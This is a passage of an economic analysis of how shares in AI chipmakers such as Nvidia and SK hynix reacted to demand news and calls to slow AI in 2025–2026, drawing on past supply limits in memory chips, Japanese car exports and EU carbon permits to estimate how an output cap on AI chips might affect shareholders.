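The table compares four chip companies on the days with the clearest news about demand. For SK hynix, the first two rows use the next trading day in Seoul after the American session, and the last row uses its US-traded shares. Some of the 2026 figures for Broadcom and AMD were recorded during the trading day.

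| Trading day in New York | News | Nvidia | Broadcom | AMD | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap models | −17% | −17% | −6% | −10% |
| 5 November 2026 | Fear of limits on data centres | −9% | −9% | −17% | −10% |
| 4 December 2026 | OpenAI reportedly behind its revenue targets | −8% | −8% | −8% | more than −5% |

SK hynix's shares fell further in November than the table shows. EconoTimes' *Trading Curbs Hit South Korean Indexes as KOSPI Falls 5.6%* (2026) reports that they had already dropped 10% on Thursday 5 November, before New York opened. Park's *Black Friday* (2026) reports that they fell another 10.44% on Friday, while Samsung's lost 6.35%. The two companies' combined market value was then 54.6% below its 25 June peak, although SK hynix's operating profit had risen in the meantime.

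The growth premium doesn't seem to explain all these falls. SK hynix's shareholders were paying nothing for growth beyond 2027, yet its shares fell as much as Nvidia's. They probably fell because weaker demand threatens the profits a memory maker already earns. If buyers stop competing for scarce memory, the company sells fewer chips and earns a smaller margin on them.

Fear of oversupply added to the losses. SK hynix fell 11.05% on 25 November (Park, 2026, *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh*). Investment banks had cut their target prices because they thought rising chip supply and more moderate demand could push memory prices down by 2028. Goldman Sachs lowered its target from 3.5 million won a share to 2 million.

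Taiwan's main index fell 3.2% on 5 November, less than South Korea's. On 20 November it fell 6.2%, ending its worst week since 1991 (Phillips, 2026, *Taiwan Stock Market Falls 6.2% to Cap Its Worst Week Since 1991*). The South Korean index lost 5.2% that day. TSMC is by far the largest company in the Taiwanese index, so its shares must have fallen sharply that week. By the end of November the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had lost a quarter of its value in two months, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St.

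#### A limit on building as a cap on data centres

A ban on new data centres takes customers away from chipmakers, but for the companies that own data centres it works much more like an output cap. It stops them and their competitors from expanding, which makes their existing buildings scarcer and should let them charge higher rents.

On 5 November shares in the data centre operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell by more than 14%. CoreWeave, which owns large numbers of Nvidia's chips and rents them out, fell 10%, and its competitor Nebius fell 15%. Investors evidently thought the lost growth outweighed any gain from scarcity.

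This reaction may not apply directly to Nvidia, because these are small companies that have borrowed heavily to expand, and several had little value beyond their plans. CoreWeave and Nebius had already lost much of their value in October because investors worried about financing. The limits would also be local, so a company blocked in Texas or Ohio would still face competition from new data centres in other states. A national or worldwide limit would protect owners of existing sites better. Still, judging by the reaction, investors may place little value on scarcity when a company's value depends mostly on growth.

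Shares in the largest chip buyers fared better. Some rose on 4 November, and on 5 November Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2.2% each. A shortage of data centres would hurt these companies, but it would also reduce their spending, which their shareholders had been complaining about.

### Nvidia's own troubles

Nvidia's shares lost 26% between the start of November and the 28th, although its revenue in the October quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). Revenue beat analysts' forecast of $108.7 billion by about $7 billion, as Jadeja's *Jensen Huang Testifies Before Congress With NVIDIA Down 31% in a Month* (2026) reports. Earnings per share rose 10% from the previous quarter, while the share price fell 48% from its October record to its close on 20 November.

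Some of that fall had nothing to do with demand for chips. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior US officials. Members of Congress have since questioned him about how some of Nvidia's most advanced chips reached China. By the morning of 30 November the share price had risen 18% from its low.

A rough comparison with the chip index suggests how much these troubles lowered Nvidia's share price. The index lost a quarter of its value over October and November. If Nvidia had fallen by the same proportion from its October peak, its shares would have been worth about $180 at the end of November, but they were trading at about $148, almost a fifth less. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it measures Nvidia's fall from a record high and the index's fall from its level at the end of September. Jadeja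 also notes that Nvidia traded at roughly 10 times forecast earnings, compared with 16 for Broadcom and 26 for AMD, which suggests that investors distrusted something about Nvidia in particular.

But subtracting the index removes some of the effect of Nvidia's own news as well. Huang's return also lifted shares in Seoul on 24 November, including SK hynix's, before the next day's losses. If trouble at Nvidia drags down its suppliers, that trouble caused part of the index's fall, and the comparison understates the resulting losses.

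#### 4 December

The two kinds of cause are almost impossible to separate in the news of 4 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter, and the news site Semafor reported the same day that Nvidia might delay its quarterly filing to regulators. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8%, and Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press and the BBC, gives similar falls for AMD and Broadcom.

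Nvidia then confirmed the delay, citing its weak internal controls, and said that investors should no longer rely on certain earlier reports by its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. Morningstar's *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026) adds that analysts are waiting to see whether Nvidia will reclassify its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, as related-party transactions, which would require it to disclose their size. Analysts at Bernstein thought investors might sell before learning the details, even if the delay turned out to concern executives' behaviour and not the figures.

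Nvidia's delayed filing may have caused part of its drop, even though AMD and Broadcom fell as much without one. Both companies had agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with large numbers of chips, and may depend on it more than Nvidia does. The OpenAI report could therefore have lowered their share prices more than Nvidia's.

If OpenAI earns less than it planned, it will find it harder to pay for the chips it has promised to buy. Chipmakers could then sell fewer chips and charge less for them, because OpenAI's competitors would have less reason to outbid OpenAI.

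### Calls to slow AI

Between July and November 2026, people whom investors had reason to take seriously made several calls to slow down AI for safety reasons. None of the news discussed so far came from anyone trying to do that.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the American government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Chip shares fell heavily that week, but most of the fall came too early to be a reaction to the request. Nvidia had fallen 4.99% on 27 July, which Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip stocks drop, oil prices plunge* (2026) attributes to worry about AI companies financing one another's purchases. South Korea's main index fell 10.84% on the 28th, but trading in Seoul ended while it was still night in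 America. Lee (2026), in *Black Tuesday*, attributes that drop to a global chip sell-off and competition from the Chinese memory maker CXMT.

The first full trading day after the letter is no more useful for judging how investors reacted to it. SK hynix fell by nearly 13% at one point on 29 July, but its management had just disappointed investors who hoped for larger payouts, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026). In New York, the Nasdaq 100 fell 2.1%, but the Federal Reserve also announced its interest rate decision that day. Investors also had little reason to react to the letter, because it asked for the means to slow AI later and did not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

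Amodei's September call for a slowdown is a cleaner test because it came at a weekend and investors had no comparable news to react to when markets opened. On Monday 14 September, Nvidia fell 3.3%, AMD 4% and the memory maker Micron about 5%, while a fund tracking the Nasdaq lost only 0.5% (*AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*, The News International, 2026). *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (Scott, 2026) reports that chip stocks fell 5.9% in a single session, more than any of these three companies lost that Monday.

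Nvidia did almost three percentage points worse than the wider technology market. Such a move is not unusual for Nvidia, but chipmakers fell together and the press linked the fall to the call. If investors thought a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by half, a 3% loss would mean they now considered a slowdown about six percentage points more likely. If they thought it would cut Nvidia's value by only a fifth, the same loss would mean an increase of 15 points.

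The shares may instead have fallen because shareholders expected smaller orders, whether or not any law passed. Anthropic buys a great deal of computing power, and the heads of OpenAI and other AI companies supported Amodei's call, so several large customers had said they would like to move more slowly.

The effect did not last. Nvidia's shares reached their record in early October, three weeks after Amodei's call. By then Sanders and Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and on 29 September AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Reuters reports that six companies, including Nvidia, agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Neither the bill nor the accord prevented the record, however shareholders first reacted.

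Amodei made his second proposal in November, when the election, Huang's resignation, new export rules and Nvidia's results were all moving the shares, so its effect can't be isolated from daily prices. At the end of the month, EconoTimes listed the Federal Reserve's policy, export controls and customers' spending plans as factors that might sway Nvidia's shares, but it did not mention laws to slow AI.

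#### Disbelief, indifference or irrelevance

A weak reaction could mean that investors do not expect a slowdown, or that they do not think one would hurt chipmakers. The second explanation is hard to accept, because chip shares lost a tenth of their value within two days in early November, when voters and governors showed that they might block data centres.

It was reasonable in September to doubt that a slowdown would happen, because Trump had rejected one, his party still controlled Congress, and the Ban Act had little chance of passing. Before trading opened on 14 September, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) predicted some pressure on chip shares but no end to the boom.

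But some of these proposals would hardly affect chip sales even if they became law. Audits and safety teams cost Nvidia almost nothing. Amodei's November plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, during which AI companies would still need chips to serve their customers. A shareholder could expect Congress to pass the whole plan and still have no reason to sell. The Ban Act is different because a long pause in developing advanced AI would probably reduce demand for chips.

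None of these proposals would limit chip production, so investors have not yet had to price in an output cap. Their calm in October therefore doesn't show that they would stay calm about one. If a cap came close to passing, the shares might react as they did to the election, when a risk that people had discussed for months suddenly became likely.

### Fewer buyers and fewer chips

Even the large falls cannot be used to estimate what a cap would cost, because they came from fears about demand. The imaginary chipmaker from earlier, which sells a million chips a year at $10,000 each and makes them for $5,000 each, shows how a fall in demand differs from a cap.

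Suppose demand from AI companies falls, and the chipmaker can sell only 800,000 chips even after lowering its price to $9,000. Its yearly profit falls 36%, from $5 billion to $3.2 billion. If demand instead stays strong and a law limits the company to the same 800,000 chips, profit stays at $5 billion if the price rises to $11,250, and grows to $5.6 billion if the price reaches $12,000. Sales volume drops by a fifth in both cases, but falling demand also lowers the price, while a cap tends to raise it.

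Shareholders should therefore lose less from a cap than from a slump in demand that reduces future sales by the same amount, if the producers keep the extra money buyers pay.

This would make the share price falls of January 2025 and November 2026 a useful upper limit on the loss from a cap if we knew how many chips investors had removed from their forecasts, but we don't. The 17% drop on the DeepSeek news might mean that shareholders were certain sales would be moderately lower, or that they saw a small chance of a collapse. A strict cap could also cut sales by many more chips than investors expected to lose after either piece of news, and shareholders could then lose more despite the higher price per chip.

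The shares of companies that already own accelerators would help to distinguish fear of weak demand from expectations of a chip shortage. When investors fear weak demand, these companies' shares fall along with the chipmakers', as CoreWeave's did on 5 November and again on 4 December, when they lost almost 12%. A cap on new chips would make the chips these companies already own more valuable. If chipmakers' shares fell and CoreWeave's rose on news of a cap, investors would be expecting a shortage. The fall in Nvidia's share price would then show how much of its lost growth investors thought higher chip prices would not replace.

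## How shares reacted when supply was limited in memory chips and other industries

Share prices have sometimes risen on news that an industry would produce less, as they did for memory chipmakers in 2023 and Japanese carmakers in 1981. In 2006, shares in European power companies fell when carbon permits turned out to be less scarce than traders had thought. But an output cap on AI chips would stop a booming industry from growing, which none of these limits did.

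### Production cuts in the memory slump

By April 2023, memory prices had fallen by about 70% in nine months, according to Inquirer Business' *Samsung to cut chip output to ride out downturn; shares rally* (2023). People were buying fewer phones and computers, and manufacturers were using up the chips they had stockpiled. TechPowerUp reports that SK hynix had an operating loss of 1.7 trillion won in the last quarter of 2022, or 22% of its revenue.

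SK hynix and Micron cut production in the autumn of 2022. Samsung, the largest memory maker, refused to join them, partly to take customers from competitors, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung’s Cut in Chip Production Is Good News For Industry* (2023). The table shows how investors reacted to each decision, without adjusting for movements in the wider market.

| Date | News | Shares of the company making the decision | Shares of competitors |
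|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2022 | SK hynix will more than halve its investment and make fewer low-profit chips | +0.4% | |
| 16 November 2022 | Micron cuts production by about 20% and gives a weaker forecast | −7% | |
| 31 January 2023 | Samsung declines to make a full production cut | −3% | SK hynix −2.2% |
| 7 April 2023 | Samsung announces a "meaningful" cut | +4.3% | SK hynix +6.3%, Micron about +7% on the next American trading day |

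Samsung's two announcements are the most useful comparison because the company first disappointed investors and then gave them what they wanted. In January it planned to invest about as much as in 2022 and to reduce output only slightly, through maintenance and equipment changes. Business Standard's *Samsung to continue with chip investment, undeterred by 8-year-low profit* quotes an analyst who said investors had hoped for a larger cut.

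When Samsung announced the cut in April, it also reported that quarterly operating profit had fallen by 96%, to about 16% below forecasts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics closes with a 4.3% rise in stock price*. The 4.3% rise therefore probably understates how much investors liked the cut. The gain lasted at least a few days, and Samsung's shares were up 5.9% by the following Wednesday, as Daum's *Samsung Electronics chip production cut shakes up industry* reports.

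The small rise in SK hynix's shares in October 2022 also came on a day of bad results. SK hynix (2022) reported a net profit of 1.1 trillion won, while analysts had expected 1.98 trillion, according to Daum's *SK hynix to halve capex ‘23 with Q3 income off over 60%*.

#### Why competitors gained more than Samsung

A company that cuts production gives up sales, but any resulting rise in price also benefits competitors that haven't cut theirs. Suppose a memory factory costs $600 a day to own and staff, and each chip adds $4 in materials and power. The factory sells 100 chips a day at $8 each and loses $200. If it cuts output to 80 chips and the price stays the same, it loses $280. The cut reduces its loss only if the price rises above $9. At a price of $11, the factory loses only $40, but an identical competitor that still makes 100 chips earns $100.

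Each company would therefore like the others to cut first, a problem that a legal limit on the whole industry would solve.

The 6.3% rise added nearly 4 trillion won to SK hynix's market capitalisation, slightly more than the company would lose in two quarters at its late-2022 rate of operating losses. This fits an SK hynix executive's view, quoted by KED Global, that memory makers would return to profit sooner than expected. The gain was modest compared with what shareholders stand to lose from a freeze on AI chips.

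Memory prices had hardly moved. Four days after the announcement, the price of a common DRAM chip for immediate delivery rose by 0.78%, its first increase in 13 months (Hwang, Kim and Choi, 2023, *DRAM prices rebound on Samsung output cut; earlier recovery eyed*). Prices under longer contracts were still low. Shareholders were paying for a recovery they expected the cut to bring sooner.

#### Why Micron's shares fell

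In its November announcement, Micron (2022) also warned that the market outlook for 2023 had weakened. Its shares fell 7% that day, according to Fierce Sensors' *Micron will drop wafer production by 20% for DRAM and NAND*. Investors learned at the same time that supply would fall and that demand was weaker than they had thought.

Micron also had less influence on prices than Samsung. It made about a quarter of the world's DRAM, so a 20% cut in its output would remove only about 5% of world supply. Samsung made over 40%, and analysts had worried that it would keep oversupplying the market while its competitors limited their output.

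Voluntary cuts nearly always come with this kind of bad news, because companies make them when orders are weak. A government would cap AI chips for other reasons, so shareholders would not have to see the cap as a sign of falling demand.

#### A surplus and a boom

In April 2023 SK hynix was losing money, so its no-growth value, based on the latest quarter, was below zero and its growth premium exceeded its entire share price. If limits on supply always hurt shares with large growth premiums, SK hynix's shares should have fallen heavily on Samsung's news.

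Memory makers' shares rose because the production cut did not reduce the future profits that shareholders expected. The companies gave up chips that few customers wanted in spring 2023, and they remained free to raise output once demand returned. A permanent cap in 2023 would have prevented the record profits that SK hynix later earned from the AI boom. The size of the growth premium therefore matters only if the limit applies in the years when the company expects to earn that growth.

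An output cap set at today's level would work the other way round, leaving current sales intact but preventing growth. A cap below today's level would also cut current sales of very profitable chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so if it sold 20% fewer products, it would need to raise prices by 19% to keep the same gross profit.

### Fear of too much supply during a boom

Investors can also want less supply when business is excellent. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that in July 2026 memory makers were earning more than ever, but their shares had stopped rising because investors feared the industry was building too many factories. By 20 July, Samsung's shares were a third below their June high, although its latest forecast had beaten expectations. SK hynix's shares had fallen by nearly 40% and Micron's by more than 30%,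 according to Financial Times figures cited by 张.

SK hynix had announced investments of 1,100 trillion won and intended to double its capacity in five years and triple it by 2034. Samsung planned to spend 2,100 trillion won on chips in South Korea by 2040, and Micron more than $250 billion in America by 2035. Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul, warned that the expansion could lead to a glut in 2028 if AI demand disappointed. Most of the new factories won't open until after 2030, so shareholders who sold in July because of these plans were looking several years ahead.

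Memory shares fell again on 13 October after the Chinese company CXMT made progress with a new chip design, even though demand for memory from AI companies was still strong (Hindustan Times' *Why are Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung stocks falling?* (2026)). The extra supply would come from a competitor, so it could only hurt SK hynix's shareholders.

These falls support the idea that SK hynix's owners would gain from a limit on the production of memory rather than accelerators, especially if it also applied to CXMT. The July figures are weaker evidence than a one-day reaction because a decline over several weeks can have many causes.

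### Japanese cars in 1981

In 1981 Japan limited its car exports to the United States at the urging of the American government, which wanted to protect jobs at American carmakers (Bryan and Humpage, 1984, *Voluntary Export Restraints*). The first-year limit was 1.68 million cars, about 8% fewer than Japan had shipped in 1980.

The Japanese trade ministry divided the total among the carmakers, largely according to their past sales, and did not charge for the quotas. If Americans paid more for the scarce cars, the carmakers and their dealers kept the extra money. An output cap with free permits for existing chipmakers would have a very similar design.

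Ries (1993), in *Windfall Profits and Vertical Relationships*, used an event study of the share prices of seven Japanese carmakers and 69 of their suppliers. He concluded that the restraint raised the profits of Japan's makers of passenger cars. Among the suppliers, only large ones and those that made specialised parts or provided specialised services appear to have benefited.

TSMC and SK hynix are large and specialised, so they look more like the suppliers that gained than the ones that didn't. They also have few competitors, which would help them demand a share of Nvidia's higher prices. But a cap on accelerators would cut orders for advanced packaging and HBM worldwide, whereas a Japanese parts maker could still supply parts for cars sold in every country except one.

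The carmakers' share of the American market had been rising quickly, and investors could reasonably have expected it to keep rising. The limit removed some of that growth, but shareholders still gained. Of these cases, this is the closest to a cap on an expanding industry, and it gives some support to the view that scarcity can make up for lost volume.

The limit was less restrictive for carmakers than a worldwide cap would have been, because they could sell more cars elsewhere. Honda also started making cars in Ohio in 1982. The quota limited the number of cars but not their value, so carmakers shipped larger and better-equipped models. Nvidia could similarly ship more powerful chips if a cap limited only the number of chips.

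Some of the gain may also have come from investors' relief that the limit wasn't stricter, because Congress had been considering a bill that would have allowed only 1.6 million Japanese cars a year. Chipmakers' shareholders might likewise welcome an output cap if they had been expecting a complete ban.

### European carbon permits in 2006

The European Union's carbon market limits pollution instead of output, but it has let researchers see unusually clearly who profits from scarcity. Since 2005, power stations and large factories have had to hand in a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments gave most of the permits away for free in the first years.

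Permits raise the price of electricity even when power stations get them for free. A coal power station that emits a tonne of carbon dioxide uses up a permit it could have sold for €28, so it generates power only if customers pay enough to cover that loss. When coal stations set the market price, every other generator receives the higher price too, including nuclear plants, which don't need permits.

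On 25 April 2006, reports began to leak that companies had emitted less carbon than traders had assumed. Permits were therefore less scarce than expected, and their price fell from €28 to €14 in three days. If the carbon limit had been hurting companies, this should have been good news for their shareholders.

*Profiting from Regulation* (Bushnell, Chong and Mansur, 2011) tested this by measuring the abnormal returns on the shares of 552 European companies over the three trading days from 26 to 28 April. Earlier leaks are less of a concern than in most event studies, because anyone who knew the emissions figures could have profited by selling permits, but the permit price had kept rising until then.

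Shares in polluting industries fell, with average abnormal returns of −1.7% for electricity and gas companies and −3.1% for makers of basic metals, compared with −0.5% for all 552 companies. The companies that lost most were in carbon-intensive industries and sold mainly within the EU, where their competitors faced the same rules. The price of electricity for later delivery in France and Germany fell by about 10%. The published version, *Profiting from Regulation* (Bushnell, Chong and Mansur, 2013), concludes that investors considered the effect on product prices as well as the cost of complying.

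The power companies show how differently a limit can affect firms in the same industry.

| Company | Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (tons) | Abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Fortum | 0.21 | −8.8% |
| British Energy | 0.11 | −7.1% |
| EDF | 0.10 | −5.0% |
| RWE | 0.91 | −4.5% |
| Drax | 1.05 | −1.9% |
| National Grid | none (owns power lines) | −0.1% |
| Iberdrola | 0.35 | +1.5% |
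| Public Power | 0.98 | +5.2% |

Fortum, British Energy and EDF relied heavily on water or nuclear power, so they had been earning the higher electricity price at little extra cost and lost the most when permits became cheap. Drax and RWE, which burned a lot of coal, also lost income but saved money on permits. Iberdrola doesn't fit the pattern, and a single share can move a few percent in three days for unrelated reasons. But Bushnell and colleagues found that, across the whole power sector, companies with higher emissions did better when permit prices fell.

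The biggest winners from the carbon limit were therefore companies that it hardly restricted. The equivalents in AI computing would be companies like CoreWeave that already own accelerators, or chipmakers in countries that hadn't adopted the cap. Nvidia would be closer to Drax, since the cap would apply to its main product.

European electricity and steel were also mature, slow-growing industries, so their shareholders had little growth to lose. Bushnell and colleagues add that the carbon market was new, that other news could have affected the shares in the same three days, and that it "would be heroic to assume" investors understood the news perfectly. When they widened the window to 30 days, their estimates became much less precise.

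### Testing the predicted pattern

According to the valuation formula, a limit on supply should help companies with small growth premiums and hurt those with large ones, provided that the limit covers the growth shareholders are paying for. The next table compares the cases with that prediction. It includes the fall in data centre shares on 5 November 2026, when investors feared widespread pauses in construction.

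| Case | Were investors paying for growth? | Would the limit prevent that growth? | Effect of the limit on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory production cuts, 2022–23 | Yes, for a recovery | No | Usually positive |
| Japanese car exports, 1981 | Probably some | Partly, in one country | Positive |
| European carbon permits, 2006 | Little | Mostly no | Positive for many companies |
| American data centres, November 2026 | Yes, a great deal | Yes | Strongly negative |

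All four rows fit the prediction, but they provide very little evidence. Only the car and carbon cases come from proper event studies. The data centre row is the most important because it resembles an output cap on AI chips, but it is also the least reliable because it is based on one bad day for small, indebted companies.

Another explanation fits the same cases about as well. Shareholders may gain when a limit restrains their competitors more than their own company. SK hynix rose more than Samsung when Samsung cut production, and nuclear generators gained more than coal burners from the carbon limit. If so, growth premiums matter less than market share, and Nvidia would still be among the likeliest losers because a cap would restrain so few competitors. The two explanations give different predictions for a company such as AMD, which has a high price-earnings ratio but is much smaller than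 Nvidia. AMD might gain from a cap if it received a generous quota.

Legal limits on other growing industries don't settle the matter either. China stopped approving new video games for most of 2018, but Tencent, its largest games company, could still sell its existing games without limit, and the freeze created no shortage that would have let it raise prices. Macau limits the number of gaming tables in its casinos, but a casino can raise the minimum bet and take more money from the same table. A proper test would need a binding limit on the whole output of a fast-growing industry, with producers free to raise prices and keep the proceeds.

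### How many free permits would compensate shareholders?

A government could auction some permits to make AI chips and give away enough others to protect shareholders. In *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies*, Bovenberg and Goulder (2001) calculated how many free permits American fossil fuel producers would need under a similar policy. They simulated the economy from 2000 to 2075 with a charge of $25 per ton of carbon, equivalent to selling permits at that price.

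If the government sold every permit, coal companies would lose 28% of their share value and oil and gas companies about 5%. To prevent any loss, it would have to give away only 4.3% of the permits in the coal industry and 15% in oil and gas. Giving them all away would raise the value of coal companies by about 1,000% and that of oil and gas companies by 29%.

A small share of the permits is enough to compensate shareholders because the permits are worth far more than the losses. In the simulation, the coal industry's permits are worth $120 billion and its shares only $17.6 billion. Selling all the permits would cost shareholders $4.9 billion, about 4% of the permits' value. Coal companies earn little compared with their costs, and they pass more than 90% of the charge on to their customers even in the short run. In other simulations that Bushnell and colleagues cite, free permits for less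 than 20% of emissions would also be enough in many industries.

#### The same calculation for Nvidia

The coal result depends on a small loss and a very large permit value. A company with a big growth premium has a large loss, so it needs many more free permits. Suppose a cap permanently freezes Nvidia's output, and an auction takes the entire increase in chip prices. Nvidia's profit then stays where it is, and its shareholders lose the growth premium. The free permits have to replace that loss:

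share of permits given away = *r* × *G* / yearly permit value after tax

where *r* is the cost of equity and *G* is the growth premium. Nvidia sells data centre products at a rate of about $430 billion a year. If their price rose by 50%, the permits would be worth about $215 billion a year before tax. The table uses a 10% cost of equity, run-rate earnings, and the same share prices as before.

| Increase in the price of Nvidia's data centre products | Free permits needed at the early December 2026 share price | Free permits needed at the October 2026 peak |
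|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83% | 361% |
| 50% | 41% | 181% |
| 100% | 21% | 90% |

A figure above 100% means even giving Nvidia all its permits would not prevent a loss. At the October peak, shareholders would have needed nearly all the permits to avoid a loss, even if chip prices had doubled. In December, if prices had risen 50%, the government could have compensated shareholders and still had more than half the permits to sell.

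Some of these percentages may be too high. If demand kept growing while output stayed frozen, permits would become more valuable every year. Permits whose value rose by 5% a year would be worth twice as much today as permits with a constant value, and the October figure for a 50% price increase would fall from 181% to 90%. If the cap froze output only after another year of growth, shareholders in December might need no free permits, because they were not paying for any growth after that year.

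The auction itself could raise the figures. AMD or Google might bid almost their entire profit per chip for a permit, and Nvidia would have to outbid them. The treasury would then collect part of Nvidia's present profit as well as the gain from scarcity, and free permits would have to make up for that lost profit too.

Bovenberg and Goulder also assume a gentler limit than a freeze. In their simulation, the number of permits grows over time, and fossil fuel producers keep expanding, but more slowly than without the policy. The producers' owners lose part of the future growth, while a permanent freeze on chips would remove all growth in volume. A cap on AI chips that rose each year would be closer to the simulation and would need fewer free permits than a freeze.

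A government would find it harder to give free permits to chipmakers than to coal companies. Under the December figures, Nvidia would receive permits worth about $89 billion a year, and Bovenberg and Goulder count every free permit as revenue the government could have used to cut other taxes.

Giving permits to Nvidia would also not compensate its suppliers. In the carbon simulation, the government gives free permits only to fossil fuel producers, and the oil refiners and power companies that buy their fuel still lose about 5% of their value. TSMC and SK hynix sell to the permit holder rather than buy from it, but they too would lose value without compensation. At the December share price, and with chips 50% more expensive, the government could compensate Nvidia's owners and still have permits left for the suppliers. At the October peak, compensating Nvidia's owners alone would have taken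 more permits than the company could use.

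## Whether owners and managers would act on a loss

A lower share price leads to political opposition only if someone with influence loses money and decides to fight. Nvidia's managers are the most likely to fight, because they own billions of dollars of its shares and already lobby against rules that limit its sales. The largest outside owners have weaker or more mixed reasons to act, since most are index funds or public bodies with other interests in AI.

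### The largest owners

| Company | Holder | Stake | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | BlackRock | 7.43% | December 2023 |
| Nvidia | Vanguard Capital Management | 7.31% | March 2026 |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, founder and chief executive | 3.58% | March 2026 |
| TSMC | National Development Fund (Taiwanese state) | 6.38% | December 2025 |
| TSMC | Government of Singapore | 2.08% | December 2025 |
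| TSMC | Norges Bank (Norwegian state) | 1.81% | December 2025 |
| SK hynix | SK Square | 20.04% | August 2026 |
| SK hynix | National Pension Service (South Korean state) | 7.88% | August 2026 |
| SK hynix | BlackRock | 5.02% | August 2026 |

The Nvidia figures come from its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), which it sends shareholders before they vote. BlackRock and Vanguard manage other people's money, much of it in index funds, which hold every company in a market index roughly in proportion to its size. Both reported their Nvidia stakes on a short form for investors who do not seek to control a company. Together they own just under the 15% that shareholders need to call a special meeting.

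TSMC's largest true owner is Taiwan's National Development Fund, which has a representative on the ten-member board, according to TSMC. Its share of the dividends for 2025 is about NT$36 billion ($1.2 billion). TSMC lists a depositary bank's 20.49% as its largest holding, but the bank keeps those shares for investors who own TSMC's US-traded stock.

Taiwan's government owns shares in TSMC, and a worldwide cap would need its cooperation. Unlike an ordinary shareholder, it can object through diplomacy. It also cares about jobs, tax revenue and Taiwan's importance to its allies, so it might resist a cap even if TSMC's share price held up.

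The SK hynix stakes come from *SK Hynix Inc (000660)*, a page on the data site Investing.com. SK Square is an investment company in the SK business group, and South Korean law requires a holding company like it to keep at least 20% of a listed subsidiary. Lee (2026) reports that when SK hynix sold new shares in America in July 2026, it issued as many as it could without SK Square losing its holding-company status. On the August figures, SK Square could sell only about 330,000 of its 146 million shares before falling below the limit. Being unable to sell out gives it a strong reason to oppose a cap, though it could sell more if SK hynix bought back shares and cancelled them.

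South Korea's government has a similar interest to Taiwan's because the country's pension service owns shares in SK hynix. A fall in the share price would weaken the fund that pays ordinary workers' pensions, and voters would notice that more readily than a loss at a foreign fund manager.

### Why an index fund would see a cap differently

An investor who owns only Nvidia shares gains whenever Nvidia charges more for its chips. An index fund also owns Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which buy a large part of those chips, so some of the extra money moves from one of its holdings to another.

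Suppose an index fund owns the same percentage of Nvidia and of the companies that buy half of Nvidia's products, and those companies can't pass Nvidia's price increases on to their customers. For every dollar the fund gains from the increases through Nvidia, it loses 50 cents through the buyers. At the early December share price, an investor with only Nvidia shares would break even on a permanent freeze if Nvidia's profit rose by 29%. The index fund would need a rise of 58%, so Nvidia would have to raise its prices by about 39% instead of 19%.

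This calculation leaves out that the cloud companies' existing accelerators would become more valuable and that the companies could no longer expand as planned. Amazon and Alphabet shares fell by only 2.2% on 5 November 2026 on fears of limits on data centres, which suggests that these two effects may nearly cancel out for the largest buyers.

Some investors have made a much narrower bet. SK hynix sold its new American shares at $149 each, according to its *Prospectus*, and raised about $26.5 billion. Renaissance Capital reports that three investment firms, Baillie Gifford, Coatue Management and Situational Awareness Partners, had said they were interested in buying $7 billion of the shares. A fund that chose SK hynix because it expects AI to grow quickly has more to lose from a cap than an index fund does, and it can sell its shares more easily.

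#### The universal owner argument

A "universal owner" is an investor so large and diversified that its returns depend on the whole economy more than on any one company. James Hawley and Andrew Williams, who developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), argued that such an investor should care about harm that one of its companies does to the others. If an oil company makes money by polluting a river, a universal owner gains on the oil company but loses on the fisheries and farms downstream.

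The same reasoning could lead a large fund to support an output cap. If advanced AI caused a financial crash, a pandemic or a war, the fund would lose money on nearly everything it owns. Suppose a cap lowered the value of the fund's portfolio by 3%. The fund would break even if the cap also made losing the whole portfolio three percentage points less likely, or a 30% crash ten points less likely. Some AI safety researchers think the danger is large enough for a strict cap to reduce it that much. Many investors would consider even a one-point reduction far too high an estimate.

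The fund's wide holdings can also give it a reason to oppose a cap. If AI makes banks, drug companies and retailers more productive, a universal owner profits from all of them, and a cap would delay those gains. The 3% loss in the example therefore has to include companies that have never bought an AI chip.

Even a fund manager who thought a cap was worthwhile might not campaign for one. The manager would have to pay for the campaign and would anger clients who disagreed, while every other investor would share the benefit. Index funds also have little reason to campaign for or against a cap, because clients judge them by how closely they follow their index. If a cap lowered the index by 3% and the fund also fell by 3%, the manager would have done the job.

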